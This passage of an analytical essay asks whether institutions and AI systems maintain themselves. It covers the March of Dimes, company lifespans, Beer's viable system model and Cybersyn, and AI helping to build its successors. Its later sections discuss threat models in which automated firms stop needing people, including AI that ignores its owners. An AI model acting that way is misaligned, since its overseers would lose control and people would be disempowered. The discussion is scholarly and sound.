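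Institutions look like better candidates for self-maintenance than machines do. The managers who hire a new engineer at a waterworks clearly belong to it, while the mechanic who replaces a car's fuel pump is arguably outside the car. Some institutions seem to keep themselves going even after they have finished the job that people set them up to do.

### A charity that outlived its purpose

In January 1938, President Franklin D. Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. It built 3,100 local chapters and paid for research and patient care with small donations from tens of millions of people, many of whom gave through an annual appeal called the March of Dimes. The foundation funded Jonas Salk, whose polio vaccine proved safe and effective in 1955.

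The foundation's leaders had expected this. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that in 1951 its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and said, "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for the foundation, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people in every region and class, because the foundation relied on small gifts from many donors. The leaders turned down old age partly because they thought it wouldn't interest the chapters, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have too little to do.

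These criteria are the best evidence that the foundation was maintaining itself. Its leaders were looking for a new disease to suit the organization, which Roosevelt had created to fight a specific one. O'Connor said it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to close a charity with so much experience. He had a point, because preserving the foundation could also be useful: Glasser was looking for problems that other agencies neglected, and a new charity would have needed years to build a similar network.

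March of Dimes, as the foundation is now called, says its new mission in July 1958 was to prevent birth defects. But O'Connor's programme at the time also included arthritis, polio and other viral diseases, and it was unpopular with the public. Donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and then fell for ten years. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor stopped paying for this care in 1960, headquarters merged chapters to save money, and many volunteers left. Donations began to recover in 1965, after the foundation handed its arthritis work to another charity and concentrated on birth defects.

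So the foundation couldn't keep itself going by planning alone. Donors had supported it to defeat polio, and many stopped when the vaccine seemed to have done so. It survived by finding another purpose that they would pay for, much as the slot machine lasts only while it makes money for its owner. If the donors are outside the foundation, it depended on outsiders for its upkeep. By 2008 it had a new name and mission and just 52 chapters, but it still funded medical research and raised money from the public.

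### How long companies last

Companies in general are much less durable than this story suggests. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 publicly traded companies in a North American database covering 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. The typical half-life was about ten years, so half of the companies that started together were gone by then. Estimates ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending on the method. The lowest is probably too low, because it leaves out companies that outlived the study.

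A company's chance of dying hardly depended on its age. If the death rate λ is constant, the share of companies still alive after t years is

S(t) = e<sup>−λt</sup>

and the half-life is ln 2 / λ. One of the estimates put λ at 0.058 a year, which gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.058, or about 12 years. At a constant rate, a company that has been on the stock market for fifty years is no more likely to disappear next year than one that has been there for five. Human death rates, by contrast, roughly double with every eight years of adult life.

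"Death" here often means a change of owner. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8%. After a takeover, a factory may go on making the same pumps with the same workers. The half-life therefore measures how long a company remains separate and publicly traded, and the work it organizes may last much longer.

The constant rate can't apply to every kind of company either. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a rate of about 0.1 a year, some 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach age 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several firms in Japan and Europe have lasted centuries. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, supposedly founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006.

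These figures are evidence against corporate immortality, but they don't show whether companies maintain themselves. A mouse's body repairs itself throughout its life, even though mice rarely live for three years. Café tumblers that break only by accident have a constant death rate, although nobody mends them. Finding out whether a company maintains itself requires tracing who replaces its people and equipment while it lasts.

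### Corporations as slow AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross thinks artificial intelligence has been around for centuries in the form of corporations. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave in Leipzig in December 2017, he calls them "very old, very slow" AIs. According to Boing Boing (2017), the writer Ted Chiang takes a similar view.

Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever this does to people. Companies have different overt goals, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance, but Stross argues that they all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue. A company that fails at this goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. A company can replace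 its employees as a body replaces its cells, and can even remove a chief executive who damages it.

The political theorist David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people built and that can do far more than any individual. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 called the state an "Artificiall Man" and wanted it to work whether its rulers were clever or foolish. Runciman thinks modern institutions have spread so widely because they can work regardless of who runs them or where. For example, Denmark and South Korea have little in common besides such institutions, yet both are prosperous.

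The analogy helps explain how a company can do something that hardly anyone in it wants. A sales manager may dislike a product but still have a target to meet. The manager's superiors answer to a board, which answers to shareholders, many of whom own their shares through pension funds and know nothing about the product. Anyone who objects may lose their job to someone who doesn't. The analogy also fits O'Connor's search for a new cause, since he changed the overt goal partly to keep the foundation going.

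But a company doesn't have one fixed goal as the paperclip maximizer does. Stross himself says in one place that companies maximize revenue and in another that they maximize the return to shareholders. These goals conflict when a company could increase its revenue by selling below cost.

A company also has to act through people, who can understand what it is doing and refuse to take part. In the 1950s, the national officials of the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation at first agreed to merge with O'Connor's foundation, but their chapters voted against the merger. The volunteers who left the March of Dimes also judged its plans by their own standards, which a liver cell can't do. Runciman accepts that states and corporations have never entirely escaped being made of people, though refusals would matter less to a company that no longer needed workers.

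Stafford Beer, the British management theorist whom Varela criticized for calling institutions autopoietic, answered this objection long before Stross's talk. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) concedes that a liver can't resign as an employee can. But he argues that the system depends on the job being done, not on who does it, so a resignation makes no difference unless the person is irreplaceable. He had known businesses to fail after losing one man who brought in 85% of their sales. His argument is good for a single resignation, but weaker when many people refuse together and nobody else will do the work.

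### The five systems of Beer's model

Beer spent thirty years trying to work out what makes a system viable, meaning capable of independent existence. He traced the idea to 1947, when he began a year in charge of an army unit of 180 soldiers who couldn't read or write. The unit seemed to behave like a single organism, although twenty of its members were replaced every fortnight. He developed the theory while working in the steel industry and later as a consultant.

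According to Beer, every viable system has five subsystems, whether it is an animal, a company or a state. A regional electricity utility with two power stations and several repair districts might have these:

| Subsystem | Its job | In the electricity utility |
|---|---|---|
| System One | Carries out the main activities | The power stations and repair districts, each with its own managers |
| System Two | Stops those activities from getting in one another's way | A shared calendar that prevents both stations from closing for repairs in the same week |
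| System Three | Runs present operations as a whole | Operations managers, who divide up money and spare parts and send inspectors to check the work |
| System Four | Watches the outside world and plans ahead | Planners, who forecast demand and study new technology |
| System Five | Sets policy and decides what the organization is | The board |

Suppose the operations managers in System Three want to rebuild an old coal-fired boiler, while the planners in System Four expect solar power to make the boiler unprofitable within ten years. To choose, the board may have to decide whether the utility is a coal company or a supplier of electricity from any source.

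Beer thought that many organizations fail at this point. Board members have usually been promoted from operations, and when something breaks down they go back to the work they know. If nobody is doing System Four's job either, the organization can react to events but can't plan. Beer compares it to a cat that has lost the higher parts of its brain and still kicks when prodded.

The model also explains why an organization's existence doesn't prove that it is viable. Companies that made whips for horse-drawn buggies were still in business when cars appeared, but many of them would soon close. Beer thought that universities and hospitals could survive at the margins of viability because they faced so little competition.

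### Requisite variety and units within units

Beer based his model on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Haff used to argue that nobody controls the technosphere. Variety is the number of different states a system can be in, and a regulator with too little of it can't keep up with disturbances. Beer thought the law was as important to management as Newton's laws are to physics.

Suppose a storm can bring down any one of twelve power lines. If the utility's control room has a separate switch for each line, it can cut off the broken line and leave the rest working. If it has only three switches, each controlling four lines, it has to cut off three undamaged lines as well.

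Beer's own contribution was to apply the law to the regulator, to the channels that carry information to it, and to the points where someone translates that information from one form to another. All three need enough variety. Twelve switches are no use if crews can report only that a line is down "in the north", or if a clerk records every fault as a "power cut". Better communication doesn't help much if the message is crude to begin with. Beer's example is an order to cut all costs by 10%. In the utility, such an order would apply equally to redecorating the offices and to trimming trees near power lines.

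There are two ways to close a gap in variety. The control room can reduce the variety that reaches it by following total demand in each district, so its staff don't need to track individual appliances. It can also increase its own variety, for example with automatic equipment that adjusts each turbine as demand changes.

The same five subsystems should appear again inside each unit of System One. Beer's theorem is that any viable system "contains, and is contained in, a viable system". A power station has its own crews, schedules, managers, planning and policy, so it can deal with most of its own problems, which would otherwise overwhelm the utility's managers. The utility is in turn one unit of the country's electricity industry.

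Beer extended the series down to cells and molecules and up to the universe. This is hard to take literally, because a molecule has no policy and doesn't plan. A turbine has no policy or plans either, so on this model it is equipment that a System One uses, not a System One itself. Beer did think a viable system could be made of metal, but it would need all five subsystems.

He also conceded that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary. System Five makes it one system by giving it an identity, and people disagree about what that identity is. He reported that shareholders, employees and customers give different answers when asked what business they are in. Defenders of organizational closure can't concede that boundaries are arbitrary, because for them the boundary has to follow from which parts maintain which.

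### Cybersyn in Chile

Beer's most ambitious application of the model was in Chile. Salvador Allende's socialist government began taking over much of the country's industry in 1970. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, asked Beer to help manage the state-run industries. A Chilean colleague recalls in the Open University's *Developing a VS method through the viable systems model and Viplan* that Beer arrived with the manuscript of *Brain of the Firm*, his first book about the model.

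The project became known as Cybersyn and had four parts:

- Cybernet, a telex network linking factories to the capital, Santiago
- Cyberstride, software that checked production figures for unexpected changes
- CHECO, a computer simulation of the Chilean economy
- an operations room where officials would sit in seven swivel chairs, look at information on screens and make decisions

The design followed Beer's nested units, from factories through branches of industry to industry as a whole. If a factory's output or supplies of raw materials changed unexpectedly, the system would alert the factory first, and would alert the next level up only if the factory hadn't solved the problem within a set time. This limited the variety reaching Santiago and gave local managers a chance to act.

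In October 1972, truck owners went on strike against a plan for a state-owned transport company. Shopkeepers and many professionals joined them, and the country risked running short of food and fuel. Officials used the telex network to learn where goods were scarce, which roads were open and which trucks were still running, then sent those trucks where people needed them most. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Beer later reported that a minister believed the government would have fallen without it.

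The telex network probably helped, but that is weak evidence for the viable system model. The operations room wasn't ready until after the strike, and the simulation never got beyond experiments. A government could have used telex machines to direct trucks without Beer's model. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet, so it is hard to say how much difference the messages made.

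According to the historian Eden Medina, about a quarter of the nationalized firms had some connection to Cybersyn by May 1973. Beer liked to recall that he had taken Allende to be System Five, and that Allende had told him it was the people. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, and neither he nor the people held that role any longer. The project ended before anyone had found out whether it could help to run an economy in ordinary times.

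The model's other applications are also hard to assess. Beer lists dozens, including a bakery, several railways and, in work by the biologist Richard Foss, a honeybee colony. He says that an experienced user can find about half a dozen causes of concern in an organization within a day or two. But most organizations have at least that many problems, and an experienced consultant might find them just as quickly by another method. The model's wide range of applications isn't strong evidence for it either, because any system can be mapped onto any other in some way. Beer accepted this, and quoted Ashby's joke that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if all that matters is that both take up space and last through time.

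### Whether institutions produce themselves

Beer also thought that institutions produce themselves. In a preface to Maturana and Varela's work, which Mingers quotes, he wrote that "any cohesive social institution is an autopoietic system". His examples included firms, schools, hospitals, government departments and whole countries. He argued that such an institution survives, that its methods of survival meet the criteria for autopoiesis, and that it may completely change its appearance and apparent purpose as it does so.

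The March of Dimes is a clear example of an institution surviving through change. But surviving change isn't enough for self-production. A church building can survive being turned into a library and then into flats without making any of its own bricks. The question is whether institutions meet the criteria for self-production, and Varela denied that they do.

In his later books, Beer used autopoiesis to explain what is wrong with some bureaucracies. He thought a healthy organization produces itself as a whole, and so does each unit of its System One. Systems Two to Five are meant to serve the whole. If one of them starts to produce itself instead, its growth harms the organization. Beer called this pathological autopoiesis.

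Suppose the utility's scheduling office asks the power stations for weekly reports. It hires staff to read them, the new staff ask for more detail, and the office hires more people to deal with the answers. Engineers at the stations then have less time for repairs. The extra reports help maintain the office, but under the rule Rider uses for panic attacks, that doesn't give them a function in the utility.

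People can easily make this diagnosis too quickly, because an inspection department may look like a waste of money for years and then prevent a boiler explosion. To check the diagnosis, the utility would have to find out how well it maintained itself without the reports or inspections over a period long enough to include rare accidents.

Beer's diagnosis also conflicts with his best-known slogan, that the purpose of a system is what it does. He meant that people shouldn't believe an organization's official aims if it constantly fails to achieve them. Taken literally, though, the slogan implies that the office fulfills its purpose by producing needless reports. To call the office pathological, Beer has to distinguish its purpose from what it does.

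Radosavljevic (2008), in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, applies the six-point test for autopoiesis to firms. Firms fail the test if their components are their employees. Radosavljevic instead treats the firm-specific parts of employees' communication as the components, and concludes that firms can be autopoietic. For instance, a control-room engineer learns a utility's own codes for reporting faults by working there, and has no use for them in another job. It is reasonable to say that the utility produces this part of what the engineer does.

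Radosavljevic adds that a firm's self-production is closely linked to that of its employees' bodies. But the firm's components are still all forms of communication, so they don't include the utility's turbines, just as in Luhmann's theory.

In Beer's model, System One includes whatever equipment a power station uses. The model is used to test whether an organization can regulate itself and adapt, which requires someone to do each of the five jobs and enough information to pass between them. It isn't used to test whether the utility produces its own equipment. Asymmetric Leadership's *Limitations with Viable Systems Modeling* (2023) describes the model as treating an enterprise as "in the business of preserving its own organization". A utility can do that while buying every turbine from abroad and hiring every engineer from another firm.

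Beer's test of viability and the test of organizational closure can disagree. Beer gave the example of an astronaut, who would die in space without a suit. He didn't think this made the astronaut any less viable, because every viable system needs suitable surroundings. On the organizational account, it also matters who makes and mends the suit. Conversely, an isolated village might come close to organizational closure by growing its own food, making its own tools and raising its own children. If nobody there planned for a drought, it would lack a System Four and fail Beer's test.

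## Whether AI that builds its successors closes the loop

AI developers now use existing models to write code for new ones, produce some of their training data and check the results. Helping to train a successor doesn't keep the existing model going, and the company usually retires that model some time after the new one is ready. So although AI might seem to replace itself as an isolated village does by raising children, it isn't obvious that this work could be a function on the organizational account.

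### Functions that reach the next generation

Semen raises the same difficulty, because it helps to produce a new animal but does nothing to maintain the animal that made it. In 2006 the philosopher Craig Delancey proposed two kinds of function, one for parts that sustain their own organism and another for parts that lead to new parts of the same type in other organisms. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, argue that one definition can cover both:

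1. An organism replaces its materials all the time, and it changes as it grows and ages.
2. If each momentary state were a separate system, nothing would maintain itself, because today's heart would be maintaining tomorrow's body.
3. Earlier and later states therefore belong to one system if the later ones get their organization from the earlier ones through an unbroken material connection.
4. A parent and its offspring have such a connection, because the egg and sperm become part of the offspring.
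5. So parent and offspring together form one self-maintaining system, and semen helps to maintain it.

Even within one body, closure takes different lengths of time. People can't stop breathing for long, but they can go without food for days, so the loop that includes the lungs is much quicker than the one that includes the stomach. Saborido and colleagues think the loop that includes reproduction simply takes longer still. Their system can be as small as one parent and one offspring, so they don't need to show that a whole species maintains itself.

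AI has trouble meeting the requirement of a material connection between parent and offspring. Saborido and colleagues rely on James Griesemer's view that parts of the parents become parts of the offspring, so that reproduction is "a flow of matter" and more than the copying of a form. When developers train a large model from scratch, they start with random numbers. The old model may supply code, text and grades, but none of its parts becomes part of the new one. Developers sometimes start from the old model's numbers instead, but they do this by copying a file, which reproduces the form without transferring matter.

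The company that trains both models does have material continuity, because it keeps most of its staff, computers and code from one model to the next. Within the company, a model is more like an enzyme than a parent, because some enzymes help make their replacements. A model that helps build its successor could have a function in the same way an enzyme does, provided the company belongs to a closed system.

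This also limits what counts as a function. Saborido and colleagues point out that some earlier theories define a function by whether a part brings about its own reproduction, and so might have to say that a tumour has a function. Similarly, a model might pass its own tendencies into its successor's training data. That would help reproduce those tendencies, but it would be a function only if it also helped maintain the company or the wider system.

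Critics objected in 2015 that extending functions across generations turns the organizational account into a historical theory. A donkey's semen exists because earlier donkeys' semen produced that donkey's ancestors, not because of anything it does itself. Its function therefore depends on what earlier semen did, much as it would under the selected-effect theory. To avoid this, a defender would have to treat the semen of many generations as a single scattered object, which the critics find outlandish. They add that hearts also help to keep the lineage going, so hearts' functions should be historical too.

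The point about hearts is the weaker one, because a heart helps maintain the body that repairs it, which is a good reason to treat it differently from semen. But the objection applies to a model's work on its successor. If a company builds a model to test code because the previous model tested code well, the new model's function depends on that history or on the company's plans.

A model can also help maintain itself while it is in service. For example, customers' fees may pay for its electricity and for replacements for failed disks. This loop still requires everything else the model depends on, though it doesn't require a theory of generations.

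### What a frontier model depends on

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. They fit the definition of a constraint because they channel the computer's calculations and stay the same while the model runs. But the weights need many other things to be of any use.

The periods in this table are rough. Each assumes that people stop renewing one item while everything else carries on.

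| What the model depends on | Who or what renews it | How long it lasts without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Engineers and automatic systems that copy the files | Years on a typical disk, though competitors may overtake the model within months |
| Training code | Engineers and AI coding agents | Years on the same machines, but perhaps months if chips or other software change |
| Data | Writers, users, paid experts and other models | Years in storage, though facts about current events go out of date within weeks |
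| Evaluation | Researchers, outside testers and models that grade other models | Months, if new models soon solve the tests |
| Data centers | Technicians, electricians and builders | Minutes or hours if the cooling fails; decades for the building |
| Power | Grid operators, fuel suppliers and repair crews | Hours or a few days on backup generators |
| Chips | Chip makers and the technicians who install them | About five years for most, but some fail within days |
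| Chip factories | Engineers, equipment makers and suppliers of chemicals | Days or weeks before production stops |
| Technicians | Families, schools and employers | A working life of about forty years, though skills go out of date sooner |
| Revenue | Customers, with investors covering any shortfall | Months or a few years, depending on the company's savings |
| Law | Legislatures, courts and officials | Decades for many statutes, but only days for enforcement |

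AI already helps renew the first four items. People do most of the work of renewing the others, except revenue, which depends on what the models can do for customers.

Whether the list forms a closed system depends partly on the period considered. Over a day, a model can answer millions of questions while automatic systems restart computers that crash. But hardly anything on the list wears out in that time, so a day without repairs isn't evidence of closure.

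Over a year, some chips and disks fail, some staff leave, and the company probably trains several models. The system now has to include technicians, recruiters and customers. It still wouldn't have to include a chip factory if it had enough spare chips.

Over ten years, the company has to replace nearly all its chips and many of its workers. The system must then include chip factories, their suppliers, power stations, schools and farms, and so much of the industrial economy. Such a system could well be closed if it includes people, but it would soon stop without them. Nobody has yet observed a full decade with today's kind of AI in the system, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

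### The software loop

AI contributes far more to renewing software than to renewing anything else on the list. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes two views of this work. Some observers think AI research is on its way to full automation, while others regard AI as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use.

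According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

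The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the report showing that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

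Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

The two statements are compatible, because AI can do much of the work without making progress faster. Suppose each new improvement takes 20% more work to find than the last, and AI raises researchers' output by 20% over the same period. Progress then continues at the same rate, although it would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks after the report, so the situation may have changed in between.

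There is better evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data on models, computing power and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without that help.

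This estimate is uncertain because the pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

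How much AI can do alone depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how coding agents, which carry out programming work in many steps, affect the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

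Agents have done worse at finding new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which recent frontier models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. This early result covers a single technique, but it suggests that writing most of the code is easier than deciding what to try.

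### When people are slow and when they are necessary

As AI writes more code, people may spend more of their time checking it. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes a team of people and AI agents in which writing software became so fast that reviewing and integrating it became the bottleneck.

Suppose a project needs 90 days of coding and 10 days of human review. If AI reduces the coding to one day, the project takes 11 days instead of 100. AI now does nearly all the coding and the project is about nine times faster, but it still can't finish without human reviewers. Further improvements in coding could save at most one more day.

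AI can therefore do more and more of the work while the loop still depends on people. A loop that didn't depend on them would continue if they stopped working. The share of code that AI writes can't distinguish these two cases. If AI wrote 99% of the code but only people could write the last 1%, the loop would still depend on them.

People can be involved without being necessary. According to The News International, Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight to reduce the risks of increasingly capable AI. If reviewers approve nearly everything and the software would work just as well without them, the company keeps them as a safeguard and could close the loop by changing its policy. If errors would build up without them until training failed, they are helping to maintain the system. Google's 88% could include both kinds of involvement. To tell them apart, the company would have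 to run comparable projects with and without human guidance, long enough for hidden errors to show their effects.

### The hardware loop

Software can resume AI training after a chip fails without repairing the chip. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant intervention by engineers.

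If each of those 220 faults had ruined a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. The real rate was probably lower, since some chips work again after a restart. At 9%, a data center that never replaced a chip would have about 39% of them left after ten years. Its cooling or power supply would almost certainly fail sooner.

AI does help in other ways with the hardware it runs on. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that used its Gemini models, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also shortened the training of Gemini models by 1% and simplified a circuit in a future Google chip, though people still had to manufacture and install the chip.

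Physical work is harder to automate than programming. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory. Replacing a pump in a data center differs from running an experiment, but both involve handling objects that may be damaged, awkwardly placed or different from what the plans show.

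Robots could take over some of this work. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble other robots for decades, sometimes unattended for weeks. In modern chip factories, automatic vehicles carry most of the silicon wafers between machines. But technicians have to change the grease in robots' joints and replace worn cables and backup batteries. If other robots did this, something would have to maintain those robots too, and the system would also need a source of cables, grease and batteries.

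For now, expanding AI requires more physical labour. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. The hardware that trains new models therefore depends on a large human workforce, even while AI writes most of the laboratories' code. But a finished data center usually employs far fewer people than it took to build, so the estimate doesn't show how many workers it would take to maintain the existing machines.

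### The money loop

AI developers use money from customers to pay for the computers that serve those customers. In the three months to September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs. It had made an operating profit the previous quarter.

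By this measure, Anthropic comes close to covering its costs. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The charge has little bearing on whether customers can pay for the models' upkeep.

The company's plans depend much more on growth. It disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments extend over many years and the company may grow quickly, so it doesn't need the money now. But if growth stopped, revenue that could maintain today's computers might not pay for the ones it has promised to use. Revenue growth had already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

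AI also makes research more expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day. If the agents' work leads to better models that attract more customers, part of the extra revenue can pay for more agents, so the software and money loops support each other. If competitors make similar improvements and prices fall, a company may have to spend more on research just to keep its customers.

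Like the slot machine, a model can earn enough to cover its upkeep without making or repairing any of its parts. Customers have to value its work, and other people have to supply electricity and chips in exchange for the money. The customers could be companies run by AI, but those companies would need income too. For the money to keep circulating without people, machines would have to supply one another with everything they needed, and payments alone can't show that they do.

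### Institutions that stop needing people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how companies might reach that point. In this scenario, software first helps managers and then replaces them, including chief executives. Companies that automate more of their work make deals faster and outcompete the rest. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, and robot factories make what they need. This network, which Critch calls the production web, eventually needs nothing from companies outside it and uses up resources that people need to survive.

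No single machine has to plan this. Critch argues that competition could keep the process going even if one company withdrew, because others would take its place. A machine in the production web could have an intrinsic function in maintaining the web, no matter how much the web harmed people.

The best objection is that companies have owners. If AI managers do what shareholders want, the shareholders can tell them to stop before the air and water run out, and governments can order every company to stop at the same time. The scenario therefore seems to require AI that ignores its owners, or owners and governments that fail to act together. Critch can reply that the second failure is common, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers. That makes the danger plausible, but people would have more chance to prevent it than if nobody could influence the network of companies.

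Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation:

1. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. This need gives people influence, in addition to what they have through voting and other formal rights.
3. AI may replace people in more and more of these roles.
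4. Institutions would then have less reason to respond to what people need.
5. Companies and states that relied on AI could also change laws and culture in ways that weakened people's remaining influence.

People could lose control gradually, without any AI system seizing power.

One objection is that institutions also look after people whose work they don't need. Many states pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway remained a democracy after oil gave its government a large income that didn't depend on most citizens' work. Laws, habits and moral beliefs can therefore protect people who have little economic power, but these examples don't show how long that protection would last if hardly anyone's work were needed. Pensioners vote, and they live among younger people who work and expect to grow old. Norway also still needs nurses, teachers and engineers.

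Kulveit and colleagues' argument that AI could disempower people doesn't require machines that can maintain themselves. Suppose a state got all its revenue from data centers maintained by 50,000 technicians. The system would still depend on people, but most of the population would have lost its bargaining power. People could therefore become disempowered long before machines formed a closed system without them.

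### Factories that build factories

A self-sufficient AI system is one that could keep itself running if everyone stopped working. Engineers have studied the physical side of this for decades. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA study from 1980, describes a design for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon using lunar soil and sunlight. The first factory would weigh about 100 tons and take about a year to make a copy.

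The team used "closure" to mean the share of what the factory needed that it could make for itself, a sense close to organizational closure. They thought 90% to 96% was realistic at first. People on Earth would supply the rest, including microelectronics and ball bearings, which are light but hard to make.

A 100-ton factory with 96% closure would still need four tons of imports for each copy. If every factory made one copy a year, one factory would become 1,024 in ten years, and the copies would have needed 4,092 tons from Earth. If the imports stopped, no more factories could be finished, even though the existing ones could make the other 96 tons of each copy. For AI, the hardest things to make include the chips it runs on.

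In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect AI first to direct human workers, then to run factories in which robots build more robots, and later perhaps to manufacture at the molecular scale. Output could rise a great deal in the first stage, but people would still do the physical work. The industrial system could begin to do without them only in the second stage.

The main objection is that a few missing skills or materials could hold up the whole process. A robot factory might make motors and frames but depend on people to repair a machine that prints circuits. Hadshar and Davidson can reply that AI able to do any intellectual work would concentrate on those gaps, and that robots need not work as people do. This is a good reply to the claim that the obstacles are permanent. But automating most of a supply chain doesn't show that the rest will soon follow,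 because the remaining jobs may be the hardest to automate.

If machines took over all the work that people now do to build and maintain them, Nicholson's argument would no longer apply to them, and they would meet much of Jaeger's requirement that an agent manufacture itself. Whether the machines' parts had intrinsic functions would then not depend on whether people counted as parts of the system.

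One could test for such a loop by withdrawing human labour from a complete industrial system, including its mines, power stations and chip factories. The machines would have to keep running without imports until they had used up their spare parts and replaced their chips, robots and factory equipment. Ten years would be long enough to test whether they could replace the chips, but power stations can last several decades, so testing their replacement could take much longer.
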